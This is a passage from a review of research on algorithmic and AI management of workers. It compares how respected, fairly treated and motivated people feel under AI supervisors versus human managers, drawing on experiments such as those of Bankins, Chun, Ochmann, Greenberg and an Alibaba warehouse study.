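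The survey cannot show that monitoring caused any of this, because each person answered it only once. Firms may be more likely to install monitoring where work is already hectic, and exhausted employees may be more aware of being monitored. Even if monitoring exhausts people, it could do so by speeding them up or by making them feel distrusted. Only the first explanation clearly favours the view that pace matters more than treatment.

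Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission, offer more direct support for that view. Using a survey of working people in all 27 EU countries, they found that those under algorithmic management had less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The links with lost discretion and more intense work were strongest where software directed how people did their tasks and how fast. The results also differed considerably between countries. Strong labour institutions may protect workers from the effects of the same software, but countries differ in many other ways. This survey too can show only associations.

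The apparent counterevidence comes from China. Qiu, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, surveyed staff aged 45 and over at 12 banks, insurers and securities firms. All of them worked under systems that scored or ranked their performance. In the first month, 400 employees reported how much they thought algorithms evaluated their work. A month later, 320 of them answered questions about organizational dehumanization, the feeling that an employer treats people as tools or interchangeable parts. After another month, 256 rated their job satisfaction. Removing careless and unmatched answers left 223 people.

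People who perceived more algorithmic evaluation tended to feel more dehumanized (correlation 0.43), and those who felt more dehumanized tended to be less satisfied with their jobs (correlation −0.51). When the researchers controlled for dehumanization, algorithmic evaluation had no significant link with satisfaction. They concluded that algorithmic evaluation lowers satisfaction mainly by making people feel dehumanized, and not through workload.

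But Qiu and colleagues never tested workload as an explanation. They adjusted for weekly hours, which averaged about 45, and two people can work the same hours at very different speeds. The sequence of surveys doesn't establish cause either. They measured each attitude only once, so they cannot tell whether employees who felt like tools in the second month had already felt that way before the first. Somebody who distrusts her employer might both notice its algorithms more and like her job less. The employees surveyed were also fairly satisfied with their jobs, with an average rating of 4.24 out of 5.

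Feeling dehumanized depends on more than manner. One of the survey's statements is that the organization would not hesitate to replace the employee with new technology if a machine could do the work. An employee who agrees may simply understand how much power her employer has over her job. Politer messages would not change that, but a guarantee against redundancy might.

Jansen (2025), in *Watched but not seen*, found a similar connection among 3,089 employees in the Netherlands. Those whom electronic devices monitored more closely felt less recognized, both at work and by society. Monitoring by supervisors or colleagues was not linked to recognition at work. This seems to conflict with Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, in which people preferred tracking by software because it freed them from human judgement. Both results could be right, since a worker may be glad to avoid human judgement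 and still mind going unnoticed. Electronic monitoring may also be more common in jobs that already have less prestige.

### Treatment as a sign of standing

Justice researchers dispute the claim that manner is secondary. In the late 1980s the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people care about fair treatment partly because they take it as a sign of how their group regards them. If a manager ignores an employee's questions about a lost bonus, she may conclude that she doesn't matter to the firm. People also read pay as a sign of regard, so a small rise can feel like an insult even to someone who doesn't need the money.

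If this is right, workers cannot rank manner and power as separate goods. Anderson herself says that hierarchies of authority, esteem and standing usually go together. Supervisors at Tyson could mock workers, and the company could keep them from the toilet, because the workers had little power to stop either.

Good treatment can also give workers some power. A picker who is told honestly how the firm calculated the picking rate can show that the calculation ignores bulky parcels, and a union can use the same information in bargaining. In a review of research on algorithmic management, Bowdler (2025) identifies worker involvement and transparency as ways to reduce its harms. Transparency overlaps with informational justice, so the finding does not clearly support either side.

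The reply is weaker in one important respect when the manager is software. When a human manager spends 20 minutes explaining a decision, the firm gives up 20 minutes of paid time, which is some evidence that it values the worker. A conversational model can be equally patient with thousands of people at little extra cost, whether or not the firm intends to listen to any of them. Its courtesy is therefore weaker evidence of their standing than a person's would be, and workers who don't realize this may think they matter more to the firm than they do.

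Pickers can still learn something from rude software, because a firm that leaves insulting messages in it could easily remove them and has not bothered to. To find out whether courteous software reflects real regard for them, pickers would have to look at what the firm does when treating them well costs money, such as whether it ever lowers the required picking rate after they show that it is too high.

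## Whether workers feel less respected by AI, and what changes that

Workers may feel less respected when software makes a decision about them, if they see a person's time and attention as a sign of respect. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same news from either a person or an AI system and asking how respectfully they were treated. In most of these experiments, people felt less respected when the news came from the AI. But the size of the gap depended heavily on what the person in the comparison did, and the gap disappeared in one experiment whose participants believed they were really applying for paid work.

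### Good news and bad news

The refused bonus was one of 24 scenarios that Bankins and colleagues wrote about hiring, training, work allocation, promotion, bonuses and dismissal. In each scenario, either a line manager or an AI gave good or bad news. The researchers recruited 638 working adults in North America and kept the 446 who passed every attention check. Each person read up to three scenarios and answered Colquitt's four questions on interpersonal justice after each one. The paper calls the result interactional justice, but the scores barely measure how well decisions were explained.

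People who imagined getting a bonus or a promotion felt more respected when a manager awarded it (3.88 on the scale from 1 to 5) than when the AI did (3.29). Those who imagined being refused one felt about equally respected by a manager (3.06) and the AI (2.92), and the difference was small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that good news from a manager also expresses appraisal respect. A manager who picks someone for promotion seems to think well of her, whereas an algorithm may only have found that her figures were high enough.

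Participants also answered five questions about mechanistic dehumanization, including whether the decision maker treated them as an object. They felt more dehumanized by the AI than by a manager, whether the news was bad (3.62 versus 3.05) or good (3.42 versus 2.53). People who got good news from the AI even felt more dehumanized than people who got bad news from a manager, although they rated their treatment as more respectful. Workers can apparently feel that a system treated them as objects without finding it rude. One reason may be that software easily scores well on the questions about politeness and improper remarks.

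Participants' written reasons follow the same pattern. When a manager gave good news, 87 per cent of the points people raised were favourable. They often said that the decision rested on relevant data or that they deserved it. When the AI gave good news, only 53 per cent of the points were favourable and a third were objections. Many people were uneasy about the process even when the AI gave them the outcome they wanted.

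Average scores did not differ significantly between the six kinds of decision, which included dismissal and access to training. That comparison pooled good and bad news from both decision makers, so it cannot show whether people mind AI more when their job is at stake. Participants also only imagined the decisions, and it is much easier to stay calm when imagining the loss of a job than when losing one.

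Other research suggests that AI may have an advantage in delivering bad news. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments that Chao and Choi ran with 2,794 people. According to a summary for managers from HKUST (2026), the Hong Kong university where Chao teaches, participants imagined being an intern or employee and accepted negative judgements from AI much more readily than from humans. They saw AI as less emotional and therefore more impartial. This partly conflicts with the findings of Bankins and colleagues, whose participants trusted the AI less than the manager after bad news (2.72 against 2.98) and thought it much less appropriate for the AI to decide. It does not conflict with their results on dehumanization, because a worker can believe that a refusal was impartial and still feel that nobody considered her.

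### The feeling of being one of many

In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked some participants about real evaluations. In each of four studies, they used three questions on respectful treatment and three on bias, all adapted from Colquitt and answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

First, 98 Americans described a job interview they'd had with an AI in the past year, and 99 others described a Zoom interview with a person. The AI interviews scored 3.91 for respect and the human ones 4.61. Participants weren't randomly assigned to their interviews, so other differences, such as the AI interviews being shorter, could have contributed to the gap. One group also received more job offers, although the paper's text and its table of correlations are inconsistent about which. Adjusting for offers, length, pay and other features reduced the estimated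 gap by about a fifth.

In the second study, Chun and colleagues dealt with this problem by recruiting 195 people whose interview had included both an AI and a human evaluator. They randomly assigned each person to recall one or the other. The AI part scored 3.80 for respect and the human part 4.30. Since everyone had experienced both, disappointment about the job cannot easily explain the difference. However, the human part of an interview usually involves more conversation, and people may have been rating that.

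In the third study, 403 people read about a performance report at an investment bank, written by either an algorithm or the employee's manager. The algorithm scored 2.59 for respect and the manager 3.53. Half the participants imagined the report was about them, and half imagined it was about an employee called Jason. The gap was nearly the same in both groups, so hurt pride is not the main explanation.

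Across the four studies, people rated the AI below human managers on both respect and freedom from bias, but the gap was about twice as large for respect. The gap in respect remained when the researchers controlled for perceived bias, while the gap in bias disappeared when they controlled for respect. In the investment bank study, people who felt equally respected thought the algorithm was less biased than the manager. A firm that proved its software unbiased might therefore still leave workers feeling disrespected.

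Some of this contrast could come from the questionnaire. In the bank study, people's answers to the three bias questions were much less consistent with each other than their answers about respect. A noisier measure tends to show smaller gaps, and controlling for it removes less of an effect. But in the fourth study both measures were reliable, and only the gap in respect was statistically significant.

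In that study, Chun and colleagues tried to find out why people feel less respected when an AI evaluates them. They asked 198 people to imagine working at an insurance company that compared all its employees' performance in one pool. Either an AI or a senior vice president evaluated them. The researchers chose a distant executive so that nobody would picture a supportive boss they knew well. The AI scored 3.04 for respect and the executive 3.49, a gap about half as large as in the bank study. Participants also rated how far the evaluation had considered their individual characteristics, giving the AI 2.74 and the executive 3.23. The difference in these ratings statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference in respect.

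The result fits the worry about individual justice, that software assesses workers only on what they have in common with others. But the researchers measured individualized consideration and did not vary it. Participants answered all the questions at about the same time, and those who gave high marks for individual attention also gave high marks for respect and fairness, with correlations of 0.72 and above. All three ratings may reflect one general impression. To show that individual attention causes felt respect, an experiment would have to give some people more attention than others, for instance by letting them tell the evaluator that they had spent two months in hospital.

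The executive's score is also odd because participants assumed more individual attention from a person, even though the scenario gave no sign that the executive had looked closely at anyone. Someone who rates a whole insurance company is unlikely to know much about any one employee. Part of the gap may therefore come from an overly favorable view of human bosses, which workers could lose once they met the executive or waited for a meeting that never happened.

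### Thoughts of quitting

Feeling dehumanized may make people want to quit. Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, tested this in three experiments on promotions and performance reviews. Nearly 700 people took part online, according to *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?*, an account from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where Choi teaches. Participants imagined that either an AI system or a human manager was deciding about them. Those who imagined the AI felt more strongly that the organization treated people as mere parts of a machine. This feeling went with less commitment to the organization and a stronger intention to quit.

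The third experiment also varied the kind of workplace, and AI decisions did more damage in organizations with a collaborative climate than in those focused on results. Choi suggests that people in a friendly firm may feel betrayed by the switch to AI because the firm has told them that relationships matter. If so, a milder reaction elsewhere doesn't necessarily mean that workers feel respected. A warehouse picker may react less because she already expects her employer to see her as a number.

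These were intentions to leave an imaginary job, whereas leaving a real one means losing wages. Choi predicts, but has not tested, that people will feel much less dehumanized when AI only assists a human decision maker. Testing this would be useful because most European companies say their software works this way. An employee who learns that her manager merely approved a score might feel no better than one whom the software refused directly.

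### Imagining an AI manager and having one

In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) argue that experiments with hypothetical scenarios exaggerate how much people mind AI managers. People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long a future event will upset them. Those who have never had an AI manager may rely on news coverage, which is mostly negative. And when asked how working for one would feel, people may instead answer the easier question of whether they like the idea now.

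Dong and colleagues also give reasons why studies of existing workplaces could err in the other direction. AI management is more common in some kinds of work than others, and the people who accept and keep those jobs may differ from everyone else. Some workers may praise the system because they fear their employer will see their answers. These studies also seldom include a comparable group with a human manager.

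In their own survey of 488 people in the UK, 66 per cent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice as many as disapproved of AI assistants (34.5 per cent) or AI co-workers (29.6 per cent). People who expected an AI manager to disrespect them were considerably less willing to accept one (correlation −0.40). Doubts about its competence mattered much less.

The researchers then gave 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a real but very brief experience of such a manager. The workers took a 100-question personality test, which lasted about 15 minutes, and could earn a $1.30 bonus if their manager judged that they had taken it seriously. The manager was an algorithm for 266 of them and a researcher for the other 238. Both applied the same rules, which caught people who gave almost the same answer throughout or said they could not count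 to twenty-five.

The next day, 363 workers returned for their evaluations, and the researchers deliberately gave half of them the wrong one. Careful workers who lost the bonus thought this was unfair, but no more so when an algorithm had judged them than when a human had. Workers with algorithmic and human managers also reported similar enjoyment and autonomy during the test, and were about equally willing to do such a task again. On the main fairness comparisons, a Bayesian analysis favoured there being no difference between the two kinds of manager by odds of roughly 16 to 1 or more.

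This is good evidence that the word "algorithm" does not by itself spoil people's experience of a small job. It is weaker evidence about respect, because Dong and colleagues asked about procedures and outcomes, not dignity or politeness. The human manager was also a stranger who sent the same short verdict as the algorithm, so workers had nothing to gain from having a person in charge. Their disappointment lasted only until the researchers explained the experiment and paid the bonuses they had wrongly withheld.

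Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024) did ask about respect in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*. They invited 801 people in the UK to apply for a special pool of participants in well-paid market research. Applicants learned only at the end that the company, Skillistic Insights, did not exist and that the researchers had accepted or rejected them at random. The experiment took place on the platform Prolific, where many people earn much of their income from such studies, so the application mattered more to them than an imagined promotion would.

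Some applicants read that an HR employee would assess them, and others read that an algorithm would. On a scale from 1 to 7, rejected applicants rated interpersonal justice at 4.53 with the employee and 4.55 with the algorithm. Accepted applicants rated it at 5.63 with the employee and 5.83 with the algorithm. Both differences could be due to chance. Being accepted raised the rating by more than a point with either assessor.

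The table compares the studies that asked about respectful treatment.

| Study | What people judged | The human alternative | Human score | AI score | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankins and colleagues | Imagined good news | Line manager | 3.88 | 3.29 | 1–5 |
| Bankins and colleagues | Imagined bad news | Line manager | 3.06 | 2.92 | 1–5 |
| Chun and colleagues | Real interviews, different people | Interviewer on Zoom | 4.61 | 3.91 | 1–5 |
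| Chun and colleagues | Two parts of one real interview | Human evaluator | 4.30 | 3.80 | 1–5 |
| Chun and colleagues | Imagined review | Own manager | 3.53 | 2.59 | 1–5 |
| Chun and colleagues | Imagined review | Distant executive | 3.49 | 3.04 | 1–5 |
| Ochmann and colleagues | Acceptance that seemed real | Unseen HR employee | 5.63 | 5.83 | 1–7 |
| Ochmann and colleagues | Rejection that seemed real | Unseen HR employee | 4.53 | 4.55 | 1–7 |

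Dong and colleagues are probably right that imagining the situation inflates the gap between how respected people feel by an AI and by a human. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because people who had been through AI interviews also felt less respected. Which human the AI is compared with seems to matter at least as much. The gap is large when people remember talking to someone or picture their own manager, smaller when they picture a distant executive, and absent when the human is only a name on a form. Bad news from an imagined line manager doesn't fit this pattern. The studies also differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only a hypothesis.

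If this holds, workers under an AI supervisor mostly miss contact with a person, and a firm would gain little by keeping a human decision maker whom they never meet. Uber's drivers felt much the same about support agents who could only send standard replies.

### A name, a face and some emojis

Ochmann and colleagues also tried to make the algorithm seem more human. Some applicants dealt with "Emily", a chat persona with a woman's photograph that greeted them, wished them luck, used emojis and made typing errors. Emily was scripted and could not respond to anything unusual an applicant wrote.

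Emily raised rejected applicants' ratings of interpersonal justice from 4.55 to about 5.4, nearly as high as the ratings from applicants the HR employee had accepted. Ratings rose less than half as much among accepted applicants, who were already fairly content. A friendly manner helped most when the news was bad, which is also when a firm has the most reason to want workers to stay calm.

The applicants were treated no better in any other respect. The decision was still random, and Emily did not make them think the outcome was fairer. They rated the procedure slightly lower with Emily than with the plain algorithm, although this could be chance. So the experiment supports the view that software can make people feel respected, and also the suspicion that a firm can achieve this without changing anything else. Applicants' overall satisfaction with the algorithm depended about three times as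 strongly on the fairness of the outcome as on interpersonal justice.

A human appearance may also affect how people react to broken promises. In two experiments reported in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026), employees imagined working for a robot manager. Some had "Robo3000", a mechanical robot based in the IT department that they could reach only by chat. Others had "Lily Adams" or "Noah Adams", who had a human face, kept office hours and worked on the same floor. The robot then broke its promises about either pay and bonuses or training and personal support.

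In the first experiment, which had 258 participants, people who missed out on promised pay rated the fairness of the outcome at 1.88 out of 7 with Robo3000 and 2.42 with Lily or Noah. Fousiani and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to handle money correctly and forgive something human-like more easily. But they had predicted a different pattern and revised their hypotheses after seeing this result. When they repeated the experiment with 248 people and different promises, human-likeness had no such direct effect on fairness ratings. It did make the robot that broke promises about pay seem slightly less rigid.

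Even the better score of 2.42 is very low, so presenting the robot as human-like did not persuade many people that losing a pay rise was fair. Fousiani and colleagues asked about distributive justice, not respect. They told participants in the human-like group to think of the robot as a person, but those participants still rated its human-likeness below the midpoint of the scale. A robot manager that shared an office with workers for a year could have a stronger effect, or could start to irritate them.

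Human-likeness can also make criticism feel worse. In *When your boss is a robot* (2022), Yam and colleagues found that people who got negative feedback from a more human-like robot supervisor were more likely to see it as abusive and to retaliate. Feedback from a plain machine seemed less personal. This fits Raveendhran and Fast's expectation that human features bring back the fear of judgement.

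These results are less contradictory than they look, because people seem to read intentions into a system with a name and a face. They then take its courtesy as kindness and its criticism as hostility. Fousiani and colleagues cite research by Yalcin and others in which people reacted less positively to favourable decisions from an algorithm than from a person, because they found it harder to see the success as their own. A human-like design reduced the difference, so it might also improve the weak reaction to good news from AI that Bankins and colleagues found. A firm could reasonably use a warm persona to announce a bonus and a plain notice to report a missed target, although workers would probably soon notice the pattern.

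The stronger objection to such personas is that they are dishonest. Lily Adams was given office hours that an AI system does not need, and Emily's typing errors served only to suggest that a person was typing. Fousiani and colleagues warn that encouraging employees to treat a system as human may make it unclear who is accountable. For example, an employee who blames Lily for a missing pay rise is blaming a system that cannot give her one.

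### What an explanation adds

Ochmann and colleagues told another group of applicants that the algorithm would consider their demographic details and mindset and compare them with earlier successful applicants. This short explanation raised ratings of informational justice by about half a point on the seven-point scale, from 3.61 to 4.09 among those rejected. Ratings of the procedure, the outcome and interpersonal treatment did not change significantly. Explanations and courtesy therefore seem to meet partly separate needs, as Colquitt's division of the justice scale implies, although Emily's chat also raised informational justice a little.

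Nothing in the explanation was true, because the researchers had chosen at random. Applicants still rated it higher for candour and good reasons, though the assessment it described never took place. The researchers told them the truth afterwards, but workers in a real firm may never find out. Somebody who can see how the system works has to check separately that its explanations are accurate, however highly workers rate them.

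*Transparency Fallacy* (2025) describes another experiment, in which an explanation did not even satisfy people. Researchers built a small work platform and told 234 people that an algorithm was choosing short surveys for them. One group got no extra information. A second saw how long each survey would take and how many points it would earn. A third had to read and acknowledge a description of how the algorithm matched and controlled workers, and a fourth got both kinds of information.

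The description of the algorithm made almost no difference by itself. Informational fairness averaged 3.19 out of 5 with it and 3.17 without it. This was despite a preliminary test in which other people found the version with the description more transparent than the one with no information. Only the group with both kinds of information scored clearly higher, at 3.61, and that result is tentative because the overall comparison of the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The times and points did make the rewards seem fairer, raising distributive fairness from 3.48 to 3.85.

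The two experiments differed in what people had at stake. Applicants to Skillistic Insights were waiting to be assessed, so they had an obvious reason to want to know how the algorithm would do it. People on the prototype platform only wanted surveys to fill in. Information about time and points could help them choose worthwhile ones, but a general explanation of matching gave them nothing to act on. Similarly, a courier would probably be less interested in a page on how an app allocates orders than in why it had stopped offering her the well-paid ones.

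Neither experiment tested explanations of individual results. Applicants learned what kinds of information the algorithm used, but not which of their answers had counted against them or what they could have done differently. Tailoring explanations to the individual is part of informational justice, and the part that a conversational model could most easily add. *Transparency Fallacy* left out interpersonal fairness on the grounds that interpersonal communication does not apply to algorithmic management. That assumption is reasonable for a page of listings, but not for an AI supervisor that talks with workers.

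### Sympathy with an AI label

Most research on conversational models and empathy comes from outside the workplace. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described difficult situations and then read replies. They felt more heard when AI had written the reply than when a person had, but less heard when they believed the reply came from AI.

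*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but some were labeled as human-written. People found those replies more empathic and supportive, though the difference shrank if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to write the reply. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and less for those that mainly showed an understanding of the situation.

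That last difference is useful for anyone who writes a supervisor's messages. A sentence like "I feel terrible about this" loses value when the worker knows it comes from an AI. A sentence like "the formula counted the two months you spent in hospital as months without sales" should lose less, because the worker can check it and it shows that the system has the relevant fact.

The results give firms a bad incentive to hide their use of AI, since an AI-written message works best when the worker thinks a person wrote it. Managers who let a model write their sympathetic emails could benefit from this for a while. Once employees began to suspect it, the findings of Rubin and colleagues suggest that they would also place less value on messages managers wrote themselves. Employees of a sincere manager would then lose something because other managers had used AI.

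A kind manner still has some benefit when people know they are dealing with an AI. Ochmann and colleagues made applicants confirm that they knew whether an algorithm or a human was assessing them, and Emily still improved their ratings. An employee who asks why her shift has moved may also want less from a reply than someone who wants comfort after a bereavement, so a polite and accurate answer might be good enough for her even if she knows it came from an AI.

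### Testing a conversational supervisor

Most of these experiments gave participants very little information about the AI. Bankins and colleagues described it as a series of rules or procedures that a system uses to decide what to do. Chun and colleagues asked participants to imagine reviews from "an algorithm" or "AI", and Dong and colleagues used a few lines of code. Emily could hold only a scripted chat, and Lily Adams was a picture and some text. None of the participants were supervised by a working language model that could reply to their objections.

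Such a model could change the results in either direction. If people feel disrespected because software ignores their circumstances, a supervisor that asks about them should close much of the gap. But if the problem is that no person has bothered with them, a fluent machine will not help much and might seem like mockery. A conversation could also raise expectations, so an employee who spends ten minutes explaining her hospital stay to an attentive chatbot may be angrier when the decision stays the same than if she had received a two-line notice.

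A field experiment could separate these possibilities. Suppose a large firm uses one formula to calculate everyone's quarterly bonus. Some employees then discuss the result with their manager, and others with a conversational model that says clearly that it is an AI. For half of each group, the manager or model can correct the bonus if the employee points out something the formula missed. For the other half, the manager or model can only explain the result. Another group receives only a written notice. The firm assigns employees at random and follows them, including those who leave, for at least a year, because a polite conversation with a machine may impress people less by the fourth time.

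The researchers would ask all nine of Colquitt's questions on interactional justice, as well as the questions on dehumanization, and would not show the employer individual answers. They would also check each explanation against the actual calculation, to catch any that were plausible but false. If scores varied about as much as in Bankins and colleagues' experiment, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a quarter-point gap, the usual standard, would require about 310 employees per group, or 1,550 in total. The real number would be higher, because colleagues compare bonuses and the firm would therefore have to assign whole teams to groups rather than individuals.

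If the model that could correct mistakes scored as well as a manager who could, and both scored better than those who could only explain, then workers would mainly want someone or something that can act on what they say. If managers scored higher even when they could change nothing, contact with a person would matter in itself. The firm could also pay randomly chosen teams a larger bonus to measure how much money makes people feel as respected as a good conversation does.

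## How felt disrespect affects obedience and effort

Workers who feel disrespected may slow down, keep ideas to themselves, take supplies home or leave. Psychologists recorded these reactions under human bosses long before software supervised anyone. Studies of AI supervisors conflict. In some, people resisted the AI or worked less. In another, they accepted lower pay from it, and in a Chinese warehouse, they worked faster.

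### Retaliation against human bosses

In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), Greenberg followed a manufacturer that had lost two large contracts. To avoid layoffs, it cut everyone's pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants in the American Midwest. At one plant, chosen at random to get a careful explanation, the company's president spent about 90 minutes with the workers. He showed them charts of the cash-flow problem, repeatedly expressed regret and answered questions for about an hour. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in 15 minutes, gave little reason beyond the lost contracts, and offered to take one or two questions before catching a plane. A third plant, where pay was not cut, served as a comparison.

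Greenberg measured theft as the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock that the company's accountants could not explain. During the ten weeks, theft averaged 3.7 per cent at the plant with normal pay, 5.7 per cent at the plant given the careful explanation and 8.9 per cent at the plant given the curt one. Twelve of the 52 workers given the curt explanation resigned in that period, compared with one worker given the careful explanation and none at the plant with normal pay.

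Workers who heard the president felt almost as fairly paid as before, although they had lost as much money as workers at the other plant. On a scale from 20 to 90, their ratings of their pay fell only from 61.2 to 59.6, while ratings at the other plant fell from 56.9 to 40.2.

Each explanation was given at only one plant, so an unknown local difference could have caused some of the gap. The careful explanation also combined better information, more sympathy, more time and a more senior speaker, so the study cannot separate the effects of informational and interpersonal justice. Someone who thinks power matters more than manner could add that the company calmed workers considerably with just an hour and a half of the president's time. But the workers did learn something useful, which was that the alternative to the pay cut was layoffs and that the cut would end after ten weeks, as it did.

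Skarlicki and Folger (1997), in *Retaliation in the Workplace*, studied less dramatic reactions in another American factory. Shop-floor workers first described what people there did to get even with the company. The researchers turned their answers into a list of 17 behaviours, including damaging equipment, calling in sick when well, working slowly on purpose and giving a colleague the silent treatment. They then approached 240 employees, and 167 gave usable answers about the fairness of their pay, the company's procedures and their supervisor's treatment of them. Co-workers on the same shift reported how often each person had done these things in the past month.

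Employees who thought their pay was unfair retaliated more only if they also thought that both the procedures and their supervisor's treatment of them were unfair. If they thought either was fair, unfair pay had no clear link with retaliation.

This suggests that sound procedures can partly make up for poor personal treatment. An AI supervisor that applied a fair rule and corrected its mistakes might provoke little retaliation even if workers found it cold. But the evidence comes from a single survey at one factory, and it could not show what caused what. The survey also counted refusing overtime and talking back to the boss as retaliation, though an employee can have good reasons for both.

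### Criticism from an "AI Technology Feed"

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) report four studies comparing surveillance by an algorithm and by a person. They examined resistance and autonomy, the feeling that one can choose how to act.

In one study, 157 university students met in small groups on Zoom to think of themes for an amusement park. They were supposedly monitored by either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", which was really a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park. Students under the AI averaged 6.1 ideas, and those under the research assistant averaged 8.4. When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 31 per cent of students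 in the AI condition criticized the surveillance, compared with 7 per cent in the human condition.

The human assistant had spoken to students, whereas the AI had sent text, so Schlund and Zitek repeated the study with 117 people and had both monitors send the same written message. The AI group again produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7) and reported less autonomy (3.9 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). Seven of the 60 people monitored by the AI criticized the surveillance, while nobody monitored by the human did.

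Schlund and Zitek's analysis gives little support for their view that the lower output was resistance. People who felt less autonomy criticized the surveillance more, but they did not produce fewer ideas. Some students may instead have been distracted or anxious. One wrote that the AI's messages made the task more stressful and less creative. Others may have been too polite to criticize a research assistant but willing to criticize a program.

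In the fourth study, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that analysed a sample of their calls. When the firm would use the analysis to evaluate them, they expected to feel less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit under the algorithm (5.20 against 4.92 out of 7), though that difference could be chance. When the firm would use the analysis only to help them improve, neither difference was significant. Teng and colleagues found a similar difference in their survey of gig workers.

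### Lower pay from an AI manager

The best-known evidence that people tolerate more from an AI comes from *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, by Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025). They built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things, and recruited 382 experienced players as workers.

Each worker first assessed their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. They then played three rounds, each giving them ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's character watched. After each round, the manager graded the worker on the same scale. A beginner grade earned nothing, intermediate earned 20 cents and advanced earned 50 cents. Workers rated the fairness of each evaluation and answered four questions about their motivation in each round.

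There were four kinds of manager, two human and two AI. Some of the human managers were people who had done especially well in training. Others received a recommendation from an AI, although their workers were told only that the manager was human. The rule-based AI used principles defined by people to grade workers on how quickly they progressed towards the pickaxe. The second AI, a decision tree, had learned from the judgements of online workers who watched recordings of the game.

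| Who graded the worker | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers' own assessment | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents, had it set their pay |

Under the rule-based AI, workers earned about 40 per cent less per round than under human managers, but they rated their evaluations about as fair and reported no clear drop in motivation. Under the decision-tree AI, they earned about 60 per cent less, rated their evaluations as less fair and reported lower motivation. Workers knew both systems only as "an AI program", so the label alone cannot explain why they stayed content under the rule-based AI.

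According to Dong and colleagues, workers stayed calmer under the rule-based AI because a disappointing grade did less damage to their sense of fairness. Among workers who called themselves intermediate, those whom a human manager graded as beginners found the evaluation much less fair than those graded as intermediate. Under the rule-based AI, this gap was less than half as large. There was no clear sign of a smaller gap with the decision tree.

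In the abstract, Dong and colleagues attribute the results to a "muted emotional response" to the AI, but they did not measure anger, hurt or any similar emotion. Their motivation questions covered enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, and their fairness questions covered the procedure and the outcome. In the discussion, they are more cautious and present the idea as one likely explanation. They infer, plausibly, that people are less inclined to read disrespect into an algorithm's decisions because they see it as impersonal.

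The grades suggest a simpler explanation, which is that workers under the rule-based AI had little reason to feel underpaid. The AI saved money mainly by withholding the top grade. It graded fewer people as beginners than human managers did, and there was no clear evidence that it graded people below their own assessment more often. Since it graded 88 per cent of rounds intermediate, most workers who thought of themselves as intermediate probably got the grade they expected. They could not know that human managers were more generous, because each worker had only one manager and could not talk to other workers. Nearly half of the decision tree's grades were beginner, which paid nothing, and workers could recognize that as harsh without any comparison.

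The sums were also small. Everyone received a fixed fee of $7.80, so the rule-based AI lowered a worker's total earnings by about 4 per cent compared with a human manager, whereas Greenberg's factory workers lost 15 per cent of their wages.

Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation", in which an AI's apparent impartiality suppresses the protests that normally restrain employers. The danger is real, but the experiment mainly shows that people do not protest against a loss they cannot see. Workers may usually be unable to see such losses on a labour platform that calculates each worker's pay separately.

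### Faster picking at Alibaba

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Workers there collected about 20 items at a time from a list. For 15 days, the researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group received each list from a person who seemed to choose it. The other scanned a barcode and got a list presented as assigned by an algorithm. The same algorithm actually assigned the lists in both groups, so neither group had easier work.

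Workers who thought an algorithm was in charge rated the assignment as fairer by about one standard deviation and picked 16 to 18 per cent faster. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other workers in the warehouse gave similar results. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the first experiment covered only 50 workers but nearly 4,500 lists, and the gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness at work.

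A human who hands out lists can give the easy ones to friends, and workers seem to have suspected this even when it wasn't happening. Before the experiment, pickers took printed lists from a pile on a table. Neither group continued to do so, so the experiment does not show whether the algorithm made people faster or the human distributor made them slower.

The pickers were paid by the hour, so the company kept the gain from their extra speed. Workers may be glad to work harder under a process they trust, but the difference these pickers trusted did not exist.

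A newer field experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly varied whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. With the algorithm, the share of cases completed on time fell by 5 percentage points. This is compatible with the Alibaba result, because in Peru the algorithm also changed which analyst got which case. Managers there used their discretion, presumably to match cases with suitable analysts, and an algorithm that lost this knowledge could slow work down even if everybody thought it fair. Such matching matters less for Alibaba's grocery lists.

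### Automated control and automated bonuses

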